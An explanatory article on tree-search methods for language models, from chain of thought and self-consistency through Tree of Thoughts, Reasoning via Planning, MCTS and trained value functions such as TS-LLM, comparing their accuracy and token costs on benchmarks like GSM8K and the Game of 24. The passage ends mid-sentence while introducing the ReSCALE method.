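# Monte Carlo tree search and tree-of-thought methods for language models

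## What does it mean for a language model to search?

Tree search methods for language models run a conventional search program on top of a large language model. The model proposes several next steps towards solving a problem. The program scores them, decides which to extend, and can abandon an unpromising line and return to an earlier point. Game-playing programs had long worked this way, most famously DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. From 2023, researchers applied the idea to arithmetic, logic and planning. Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning used the language model itself to score the steps, while TS-LLM and rStar-Math trained separate models for this. In 2025, reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in one long text, overtook all these methods.

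### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) sets out:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

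A language model computes each token's probability from all the tokens before it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Neither method goes back to change an earlier token.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, in one continuous text. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One of their test questions asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word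 problems, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain at 16% to 47%.

When Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no chain of thought. The same was true when the reasoning came after the answer. So to improve accuracy, the steps have to be in words and come before the answer, presumably because the later text builds on them.

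That dependence also makes a single chain fragile. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step that is correct in itself but rests on a faulty premise. For example, if the model had written 23 − 20 = 4, the next step, 4 + 6 = 10, would be correct addition but give the wrong answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of how errors left in the text might raise later failure rates. The chance of failure at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the failure rate after clean steps and c is the influence of earlier errors. With q at 2% and c at 0.1, the tenth step fails about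 4.7% of the time. This is only an intuition, since the paper fits neither parameter to data.

An early mistake does not always make the final answer wrong, though. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews experiments in which tampering early in a chain did more harm than tampering late, yet cutting a chain short often left the final answer unchanged. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from one model, they judged 46% almost correct, with a calculation slip or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. A method that can return to the point just before a slip could help with the near misses, but much less where the model misread the question.

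### Sampling more chains

The easiest remedy to program is to start again many times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 separate chains for each question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for one greedy chain to 74.4%. A much weaker 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

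They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model had assigned about the same probability to right and wrong chains. The result is a reason to be cautious about using a model's own confidence to guide a search.

Majority voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) models each sample as a biased coin that comes up correct with probability p. As samples accumulate, the majority settles on the right answer if p is above one half and on a wrong one if p is below it. With three samples, the majority is correct with probability 0.65 when p is 0.6, and 0.35 when p is 0.4. Real wrong answers tend to scatter, so the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. Voting also needs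 answers that a program can match, so it suits numbers and multiple choice but not proofs or essays.

Best-of-N samples N complete answers and, instead of taking a vote, keeps the one that a scorer or checker ranks highest. With a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, it can pick out a correct answer that appeared only once in 40 attempts, which a vote would discard. If the scorer is noisy, best-of-N may choose a wrong answer that scores well, and *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting in that case.

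When no exact checker exists, researchers train a reward model to score the output. An outcome reward model scores complete answers. A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps, so it can provide feedback before there is an answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that labels for single steps are expensive and hard to collect at scale.

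Neither self-consistency nor best-of-N corrects or stops a chain while the model is writing it. If the model makes the same mistake in the second line of thirty out of forty chains, it still spends compute finishing all thirty wrong solutions.

### A tree of partial solutions

Tree search tries to save money by working on unfinished solutions. Each node holds the problem and the steps taken so far, and the root holds only the problem. A step, or "thought", is a unit of reasoning, such as an equation or a sentence, that the search treats as a single move. A language model, called the policy model, proposes next steps. A value function estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct answer.

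In the apple problem, the policy model might propose "23 − 20 = 3", "23 + 6 = 29" and "20 + 6 = 26" at the root. The first two both lead to 9, because subtracting 20 and adding 6 can come in either order. The third is correct arithmetic but doesn't help solve the problem, so a good value function would give it a low score. A trajectory is a complete path from the problem to a final answer.

The designer of a search must choose how much text counts as one step. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, compare sentences with single tokens. Using sentences keeps the tree shallow, but the program can sample only a few of the endless possible ones. Tokens come from a fixed list, but the tree becomes very deep. For GSM8K they used sentences, with at most six children per node and eight levels. A tree of that size can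 contain about 1.7 million trajectories, so any search has to leave nearly all of them unvisited.

Breadth-first search goes through the tree level by level. Versions for language models usually keep only a few of the best-scoring nodes at each level. Depth-first search follows one path down and backs up when the path ends or its score falls below a threshold. Tree of Thoughts uses both. Both methods are easy to build and work well when the scores are accurate. But if the program prunes a branch because of a low early score, it does not return to that branch, even if the score was wrong.

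### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Reasoning via Planning uses, treats every score as provisional. It comes from computer Go. Go has an estimated 10^170 positions, compared with 10^47 for chess, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Programmers had no quick formula for judging a Go position, so some had the program play random moves to the end of the game many times and count the wins. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined these random playouts with a tree that grows towards promising moves.

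Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, describe how the four phases of MCTS carry over to text:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program moves from child to child, following a rule that weighs a child's estimated value against how rarely the search has visited it, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion. The language model proposes several next steps from that node, and each becomes a new child.
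3. Simulation. The program continues from there, usually to a final answer, to see how the line turns out. This is a rollout.
4. Backpropagation. The result travels back up the path, and every node on it updates its visit count and average value. (The algorithm of the same name for training neural networks is something else.)

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. A game program then plays the move it has explored most. For reasoning problems, Hao and colleagues often did best by returning the single path with the highest reward.

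The usual selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each node the program picks the child with the highest score:

UCT score = Q(s,a) + w · √( ln N(parent) / N(child) )

Here Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking step a from node s, N counts visits, and w sets the weight of exploration. The square root term favors children that the search has rarely visited. It shrinks each time the search visits a child and grows slowly while the search visits other children.

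Suppose w is 1 and a parent has 10 visits. Child A has an average value of 0.6 over 7 visits, and child B has 0.4 over 3.

| | Value | Visits | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, parent at 10 visits | 0.6 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| B, parent at 10 visits | 0.4 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| A, parent at 11 visits | 0.6 | 7 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| B, parent at 11 visits | 0.3 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.07 |

The program chooses B, although A looks better so far, because three visits provide little evidence. Suppose the visit to B returns 0. B's average drops to 0.3, its bonus shrinks, and the search goes back to A. It will return to B if A gives poor results or receives enough visits.

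The search's behaviour depends heavily on w. At w = 0.5, the program would have stayed with A. Too large an exploration bonus wastes effort. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an MCTS run on a maths problem in which the search kept abandoning steps with value estimates as high as 1.0. The paper attributes this to the exploration bonus, but it does not report extensive tests of other settings.

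### What AlphaZero had and text lacks

Much of this work follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced random playouts with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result (the value). MCTS uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to.

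AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. The number of times the simulations visited each move was generally a better guide than the network's first guess, because it rested on looking ahead. At the end of each game, the rules determined the result, scored as +1, 0 or −1. The training procedure then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the visit counts and its value estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the search better in later games, which produced better training data. After starting from random play and training this way, AlphaZero played 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish without losing one. Its network's judgement made up for searching far fewer positions, 80,000 a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

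Language allows far more continuations than chess or Go. AlphaZero's encoding of chess has 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and its encoding of Go has 362. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of just twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, and the policy model gives them negligible probability. But the search can then choose only among the few steps sampled from the model, so no selection rule will find the right step if it was not sampled.

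Language-model search also differs from search in chess in having no rules that settle the outcome. A finished chess game has an undisputed result, and self-play can produce as many finished games as computing time allows, but a half-written solution has no such result to learn from. For training problems with known answers, a program can at least check the final answer. A new question from a user has no known answer to check against, although code that comes with tests is a partial exception. Otherwise the value function has to be a guess, made by the language model itself or by a model trained for the purpose, and the search will follow that guess where it is wrong as readily as where it is right. Wei and colleagues report in their survey that when scores track correctness only weakly, more search can make the answers worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports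 an attempt to use MCTS and names the size of the search space and the difficulty of training a good value model as obstacles.

### Counting tokens, not answers

A search may generate dozens of partial answers before it returns a complete one. Feng and colleagues point out that earlier tree-search papers compared methods at an equal number of final answers, which left out this extra work. In their GSM8K tests, a single greedy chain used 98 tokens on average, while one version of MCTS used 561 tokens per answer and another used about 3,400. With 3,400 tokens, a user could instead sample about 35 chains and take a vote, so a fair test would compare the second version of MCTS with that vote.

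Changing the baseline can reverse the result of a comparison. In their study of token budgets, Wang and colleagues gave self-consistency and several more elaborate methods the same budget of at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. The elaborate methods included multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model revise their answers after reading each other's, and Reflexion, in which a model critiques its failed attempts and retries. Self-consistency beat both on four of five datasets and matched them on the fifth. Much of the advantage credited to the elaborate methods' design had come from extra computation.

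Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation. A token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly ten times as much computation as one from a model with 7 billion, and the value function may itself be a large model. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues therefore proposes multiplying twice the number of parameters by the number of tokens, separately for the policy model and the evaluator, then adding the two results and the computation used by any outside checker. Many published papers leave out the evaluator's tokens, and the survey concludes that their results can't be ranked fairly without running the methods again. Waiting time also matters, because separate chains can run in parallel, while a tree search often needs one result before it can choose where to search next. In the MCTS run in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, which estimated values from rollouts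 alone, a single tree for one maths problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour.

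## What did search gain when the model judged its own steps?

Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning, both published in May 2023, prompted an existing language model to propose steps and judge them, without any further training. The gains were very large on a few puzzles but small on ordinary word problems, where a plain vote over separate reasoning chains often did as well with fewer tokens.

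### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, describe a framework that leaves four choices to whoever applies it:

1. How to divide the problem. A thought should be small enough for the model to write several sensible alternatives, and large enough to judge. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write coherently.
2. How to generate thoughts. Paragraphs come out different each time, so the program can sample them separately. Single words or equations would often repeat, so one prompt asks for a list of different options.
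3. How to evaluate them. The model can rate each partial solution by itself, with a number or a label. Where quality is hard to rate, as with prose, it compares several candidates and votes for one.
4. How to search. The paper uses breadth-first and depth-first search and leaves MCTS to later work.

The best-known test of tree-of-thought methods is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one thought, so the tree has three levels.

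At the root, GPT-4 lists possible first equations and the numbers that each leaves over. A second prompt then asks whether those numbers can still reach 24: "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model tries a few combinations, and it can dismiss numbers that are plainly too big or too small. Here are six possible first steps, with the verdict that a perfect judge would give:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
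|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: (19 − 13) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 + 13 = 17 | 9, 10, 17 | No |

The program asks the model to rate each candidate three times and keeps the five best. From these six, a perfect judge would keep the four good steps and one dead end, which does no harm. The program then expands all five. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6 and should be rated "sure", or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and cannot make 24. The program again keeps the best five across all branches, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the puzzle. Because the program keeps five candidates instead of one, a single bad rating rarely ruins the search.

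Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that orders them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked by a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, one candidate kept | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, five candidates kept | 74% |

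Voting helps little when only 4% of the chains are right. About 60% of the chains had failed after the first equation, because the model chose a step like 4 + 9 before checking where it led. The tree lets the program check the leftover numbers before choosing a step.

This gain did not come simply from generating more tokens. The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, against 6,700 for 100 chains, and it had no perfect checker to pick the answer. The paper's appendix lists the cost per puzzle as $0.74 for the tree and $0.47 for the chains. One of the tree's figures is probably wrong, because its tokens would cost only about $0.37 at the prices that fit the paper's other cost figures (roughly 6 cents per thousand tokens generated and 3 cents per thousand read). Even at the higher price, the tree solved about 50% more puzzles for about 60% more money.

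The method needed a strong model, since GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles with it. When GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 judged them, the score was 64%. When they swapped roles, it was 31%. So judging equations was easier than proposing good ones in this task, presumably because it takes only a few sums to check whether two or three small numbers can make 24.

### Passages and crosswords

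To test creative writing, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of the sentences. With tree of thought, the model wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. GPT-4 scored the resulting passages 7.56 out of 10 on average, against 6.93 for passages written after a single plan. Some of the paper's authors also compared 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced which passage. They preferred the tree-of-thought passage in 41 pairs and the single-plan passage in 21, and found 38 about equal. Tree of thought cost $0.32 per passage instead of $0.07. However, passages that GPT-4 wrote directly and then revised up to five times scored 7.67, slightly above tree of thought, so it is hard to attribute the gain to branching in particular.

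The crosswords were 5×5 grids, and the program searched depth-first, backtracking whenever GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. It got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, compared with 15.6% of words and about 1% of puzzles for chain of thought. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of words right.

GPT-4 also sometimes misjudged correct answers. One answer was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it took for a typo. When the researchers switched off pruning, the program found correct grids for four puzzles, three of which it had missed with pruning on. Even so, pruning helped overall. Without it, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, probably because the search used up its 100 steps on bad branches.

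### Reasoning via Planning

A chain of thought for a planning problem is a list of actions, and the model has to track their effects without writing them down. In Reasoning via Planning, Hao and colleagues have the model write down the state after each action. They use one prompt to make the model an agent that proposes actions and another to make the same model a "world model" that predicts the next state.

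The main example is Blocksworld, a task of rearranging a few coloured blocks into given stacks. A state describes which block is on which, and an action picks up, puts down, stacks or unstacks a block. In a word problem, an action is a smaller question, such as how old someone was four years ago, and the new state includes its answer. In a logic problem, an action is the choice of a rule, and the new state is the fact that follows from it.

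The method can draw on four kinds of reward for a step:

- The probability that the model assigns to the action, as a measure of its first instinct.
- Its confidence in the new state. The program samples several answers to the smaller question and takes the share that agree, which amounts to self-consistency on a single step.
- Self-evaluation. The program asks the model whether the step is correct and reads off the probability of "Yes".
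- A rule written for the task. In Blocksworld, this counts how many of the goal's conditions the new state meets.

In MCTS, these rewards replace a game's final result. At each step of a rollout, the program takes the action with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that require a lot of compute, such as the one that needs several sampled answers. For steps the search has not yet tried, the UCT rule uses a reward that takes little compute in place of the value it needs.

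For word problems, a step's value is the highest average reward on any continuation found so far. A continuation with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 averages 0.7, while one with three rewards of 0.6 has a larger total but averages only 0.6. Averaging therefore keeps a solution from scoring higher just because it is longer.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on 201 Blocksworld problems using LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta. The last column below shows the results weighted by the number of problems of each length.

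| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% | 48% |
| LLaMA-33B with planning, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% | 54% |
| LLaMA-33B with planning, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% | 64% |

The paper's main claim is that a much weaker model beat GPT-4 by 33% in relative terms (64% against 48%). Nearly all of that lead comes from the shorter problems, and the two were about level on six-step problems. More attempts alone did not help LLaMA much. When it sampled ten plans and got credit if any one was right, it solved 7% of four-step problems and none of the six-step ones.

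On GSM8K, ten iterations scored 48.6%, slightly above the 46.8% for a vote over ten chains. Combining the answers from all iterations raised the score to 51.6%. An iteration takes more compute than a chain, because it generates and scores several options at each new step. On PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, the method answered 94.2% correctly, compared with 89.8% for voting. It also got the whole proof right in 78.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for a single chain.

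### What people had built in

The comparison with GPT-4 in Blocksworld does not isolate the effect of search, because the planning system had help that GPT-4 did not. The program found the legal moves in each state, so LLaMA only had to choose among them and predict their effects. The program also compared each predicted state with the goal and added a reward for every goal condition met.

Hao and colleagues tested how much the rewards mattered. With the action's probability and the goal reward together, the success rate was 88%. This matches the main result for four-step problems, so the test probably used those. The rate was 46% with the action's probability alone and 21% with the goal reward alone. With only the model's self-evaluation as the reward, it was 14%, even though the program still supplied the legal moves. Search guided by the action's probability alone still did far better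 than a single chain, which succeeded 2% of the time. But about half of the final result depended on the goal reward, a rule that a person had written for this puzzle.

Tree of Thoughts got similar help from people, who decided that a thought in the Game of 24 should be one equation with the leftover numbers listed beside it. This makes a partial solution easy to judge. In the crosswords, the program turned each filled word into letter constraints for the others. Someone has to repeat this work for every new kind of problem. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on newer models in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, but they tested Reasoning via Planning on only eight of their eleven tasks because it needed so much prompt writing.

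### Ordinary problems and unreliable judges

A version of Tree of Thoughts with no task-specific format gained much less. In Yao and colleagues' own test on 100 GSM8K questions, it raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, it raised the score from 82% to 83%.

With token counts included, the comparison looks worse for search. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares the methods on GSM8K using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

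| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 150 | 77.6% |
| Vote over 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0% |
| Reasoning via Planning | 18,600 | 86.2% |

Voting was the most accurate of the four and used about half as many tokens as Tree of Thoughts. Parashar and colleagues found similar results for Tree of Thoughts on arithmetic, where the model often selected wrong steps. Reasoning via Planning made modest gains on GSM8K, but on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, it scored lower than a vote over only five chains. However, both tree methods helped Llama models on StrategyQA.

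*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate a judge must be for tree search to help. It simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly reversing correct verdicts, on GSM8K and on turning questions into database queries. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only when accuracy reached about 90%. The best real judge tested, GPT-4 Turbo, could tell a correct program from a wrong one 94% of the time on GSM8K but only 76% on the database tasks. With language models as judges, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods and gained almost nothing. This is a good reason to train a separate value function, which generally works better than prompting a model for scores.

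Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 criticise its own complete answers and try again, using tasks that included the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles. This lowered accuracy in almost every domain, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. Using an exact outside checker instead raised accuracy, and most of that gain remained when the program just repeated the original question until an answer passed.

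These results are compatible with the 74% from Tree of Thoughts because the set-ups differ. In Tree of Thoughts, the model has the easier task of judging whether a few leftover numbers can make 24. A wrong "impossible" there removes just one candidate out of many, whereas a wrong rejection in the self-criticism loop discards a finished solution. A model can therefore help guide a search even if it is poor at judging final answers.

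### Larger budgets

If search is worth the extra computation, using more tokens should produce better answers. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* on two later methods derived from Tree of Thoughts. DPTS is based on MCTS. SSDP saves tokens by merging steps with similar meanings. It converts each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and when two neighbouring steps have a similarity above 0.75, it keeps one and permanently discards the other's unexplored branches. The researchers ran both methods with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, with budgets of 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens per problem.

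On MATH-500 with the smaller model, DPTS reached a complete answer, right or wrong, on only 29.4% of problems at 3,000 tokens, rising to 71.2% at 10,000. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%. DPTS was no faster with the larger model, reaching an answer on 26% of problems at the lowest budget. MCTS needs many rollouts before its value estimates become informative, and a small budget can run out before then.

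With the larger model, SSDP was already 47.8% accurate on MATH-500 at a budget of 3,000 tokens, but it stopped after about 2,000 tokens whatever the budget. This early stopping was worst with the smaller model on GSM8K, where the search ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the lowest budget and accuracy stayed around 24% as the budget grew. The researchers suggest that a small model represents different steps too similarly, so SSDP merges lines of reasoning that it should keep separate.

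Extra budget helped one method but not the other. The study leaves open whether either method is a good use of that budget, because it compares them only with each other and not with voting at the same budgets. It also doesn't test the original 2023 program, though that program is similarly rigid. With five candidates and three levels, it does about the same amount of work on every puzzle.

### Letting the model write the search

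Some researchers objected to using a language model inside the search loop at all. In *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) counted the calls each method makes to the model. For one Game of 24 puzzle, Tree of Thoughts expands up to 15 nodes and evaluates 45, for a total of up to 60 calls. For Reasoning via Planning, the number of calls grows with the product of the number of rollouts, the options per step and the depth.

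They proposed asking the model to write two functions instead. One lists every state that can follow from a given state, and the other checks whether a state is the goal. An ordinary breadth-first search then uses both functions without calling the model again. In five trials, DeepSeek-Coder-33B needed two exchanges on average to write a correct version of the first function. With each of the five versions, the search solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. Each run through the whole set took 3.6 to 6.9 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4.

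This makes the 74% much less impressive. Four numbers give at most 4,573 states, so a computer can check them all without judging which look promising. The expanded version of the paper, *Thought of Search* (2024), reports 100% accuracy on four sets of problems with a few model calls, where the methods it compares needed hundreds of thousands. A person still had to correct the code. In the follow-up *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced that person's feedback with automatic tests, and GPT-4o then needed between two and six calls on average for a whole type of problem. They also raise the possibility that the earlier search methods owed some of their accuracy to memorized puzzles.

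The crossword comparison is less fair because Cao and colleagues' code received a list of possible answers for every clue, whereas GPT-4 had to generate the words itself. Blind search also quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. By the same count, five starting numbers give about 274,000 states, and six give over 24 million. For larger problems, the program needs a way to estimate which states are promising, although a model can try to write that as code too.

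Hao and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that planning with code works only in narrow domains, while their method can handle open-ended problems such as mathematics and logic. Their own logic example, PrOntoQA, counts against this argument because its sentences come from a script and it was one of the sets that the code solved completely. The argument is stronger for word problems and prose, where nobody can list every possible next step in advance. Those are also the tasks on which using the model's own judgement had gained the least over voting or revision.

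## What did trained value models add?

Researchers next trained models to judge partial solutions. On puzzles, these value functions were far more reliable than models prompted to do the same job, and they made deeper searches worthwhile. On ordinary word problems, sampling complete answers and scoring them with a trained model worked about as well as searching. In January 2025, rStar-Math made much larger gains on competition problems by repeatedly retraining both the model that proposes steps and the model that judges them, but it used a great many tokens.

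### Learning to judge a step

Feng and colleagues built TS-LLM in 2023 from LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They trained one version on worked examples to write solutions step by step, and it acts as the policy model. A second version acts as the value function and has a new output layer that produces a single number instead of a probability for each token.

The policy model writes up to 51 different solutions to each training problem, and a program checks the final answers. Every step in a solution gets the same label, +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, so nobody has to label steps individually. Training reduces the squared difference between the value function's output and these labels. If solutions that begin with "23 − 20 = 3" are correct seven times in ten, the labels for that opening average 0.4, which is the output that minimizes the squared error. An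 outcome reward model learns from the same data.

To compare judges, Feng and colleagues kept the policy model and the breadth-first search the same and changed only the value function:

| Value function | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, trained | 52.5% | 64.8% |

The trained judge beat a much stronger general model, though it had the advantage of specialized practice. It had learned from solutions to 1,000 Game of 24 puzzles before the test on the 362 hardest ones, while GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in its prompt and rated each candidate once. (Tree of Thoughts had asked for three ratings.)

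A trained value function is also more useful when the candidate steps are good. When GPT-3.5 proposed the steps instead, the value function raised the Game of 24 score only from 15.5% to 19.1%. GPT-3.5 had no training on the puzzle, and the value function had learned from another model's solutions.

### Using the estimate before the answer is complete

As in AlphaZero, the program can score a half-finished solution with the value function and pass that estimate back up the tree without completing the solution first. Feng and colleagues' main version, MCTS-α, runs a few simulations from the current node (five for most tasks, ten for the deepest trees), takes the most visited child as the next step, and repeats from there. It can't return to an earlier step. A second version, MCTS-Rollout, restarts from the original problem each time, so it can revise early choices but uses more tokens.

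Both versions use AlphaZero's selection rule, which adds this bonus to a step's estimated value:

bonus = c · p(step) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(child))

Here p is the probability that the policy model gives the step, and c has the same role as w in UCT. An unvisited step with a probability of 0.5 gets five times the bonus of an unvisited step with a probability of 0.1, whereas UCT would treat the two equally.

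Lookahead made little difference on GSM8K, where solutions are short, but a large one in chess endgames with two kings and a queen, where the tree could be 50 moves deep. There, taking the highest-value move each time won 67.8% of games, while MCTS-α won 96.9%.

In most tasks a step was a sentence or, in chess, a move, but in an alignment task each step was a single token and the tree could be 64 tokens deep. The goal was to write replies that score highly with a reward model trained on human preferences. Always following the value function gave an average reward of −1.30, worse than the 0.32 for ordinary greedy decoding, and a sample reply was barely grammatical. MCTS-α scored 2.22, probably because its bonus keeps the search close to text to which the policy model assigns high probability.

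### The same number of tokens

Feng and colleagues also tested simple sampling with a similar token budget. The policy model wrote several complete solutions, and the program chose among them by a plain vote or with the outcome reward model. For GSM8K and the Game of 24, the program added up the reward model's scores for each distinct answer and chose the one with the highest total. For chess, the figure is the best result among the samples. Average token counts are in brackets.

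| Method | GSM8K | Game of 24 | Chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 41.4% (98) | 12.7% (76) | 58.1% (37) |
| Samples, plain vote | 46.8% (500) | 14.6% (684) | – |
| Samples, outcome reward model | 52.3% (500) | 50.6% (684) | 73.8% (782) |
| Breadth-first search | 52.5% (485) | 64.8% (369) | 67.8% (402) |
| MCTS-α | 51.9% (561) | 63.3% (412) | 96.9% (797) |
| MCTS-Rollout | 47.8% (3,400) | 71.3% (670) | 98.8% (615) |

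On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain comes from the trained scorer, which works without tree search. Tree search was clearly better in the Game of 24 and chess, where a bad early choice ruins every later step.

Even in the Game of 24, the advantage was mostly efficiency. Sampling with the outcome reward model solved 84.3% of puzzles using 100 samples per puzzle, or about 7,900 tokens. Running MCTS-α twenty times on fresh trees gave the same score and used 8,300 tokens. But when Feng and colleagues allowed 50 children per node instead of 20, a single run of MCTS-Rollout solved 80.7% with 833 tokens, while sampling needed around 4,000 to get close.

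Search compares less favorably on running time, which includes the value function's computation. On GSM8K, MCTS-α took 0.41 seconds per problem and scored 52%. Sampling ten chains took 0.37 seconds, despite producing nearly twice as many tokens, and scored about 57% with the reward model. The search code was a prototype that repeated many calculations, so better engineering could narrow the gap in running time.

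### Training on what the search finds

AlphaZero used its search results to improve its network, and TS-LLM can do the same. It searches for solutions to the training problems, and the policy model trains on those that reach the right answer. The value function and the outcome reward model train on all the solutions, right and wrong. In principle, the improved models make the next search better.

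Feng and colleagues ran one round of this. On GSM8K, the policy model's greedy accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. But rejection sampling, which samples solutions without tree search and trains on the correct ones, reached 47.5%. MCTS-α also improved, from 51.9% with the old models to 56.5% with the retrained ones.

On the alignment task, one round raised the greedy reward from 0.39 to 1.87, ahead of rejection sampling at 1.16. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 2.53. Feng and colleagues cautioned that the comparison isn't fully fair, because PPO updates the model many times and their method had updated it only once. They expected more rounds to make their method more competitive but did not test this.

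### When more search lowered accuracy

Feng and colleagues mostly used small searches. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) repeated Feng's set-up with LLaMA2-7B and found that accuracy eventually fell as they increased the width, depth and number of simulations. In searches that ended in wrong answers, they found that most visits had gone to a few steps. Since the program chooses the most visited step, it could choose one it had favored early just because the search kept returning to it.

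Their alternative, ReSCALE, changes how the program divides its visits at the root and leaves the language model and value function as they are. It has two main parts:

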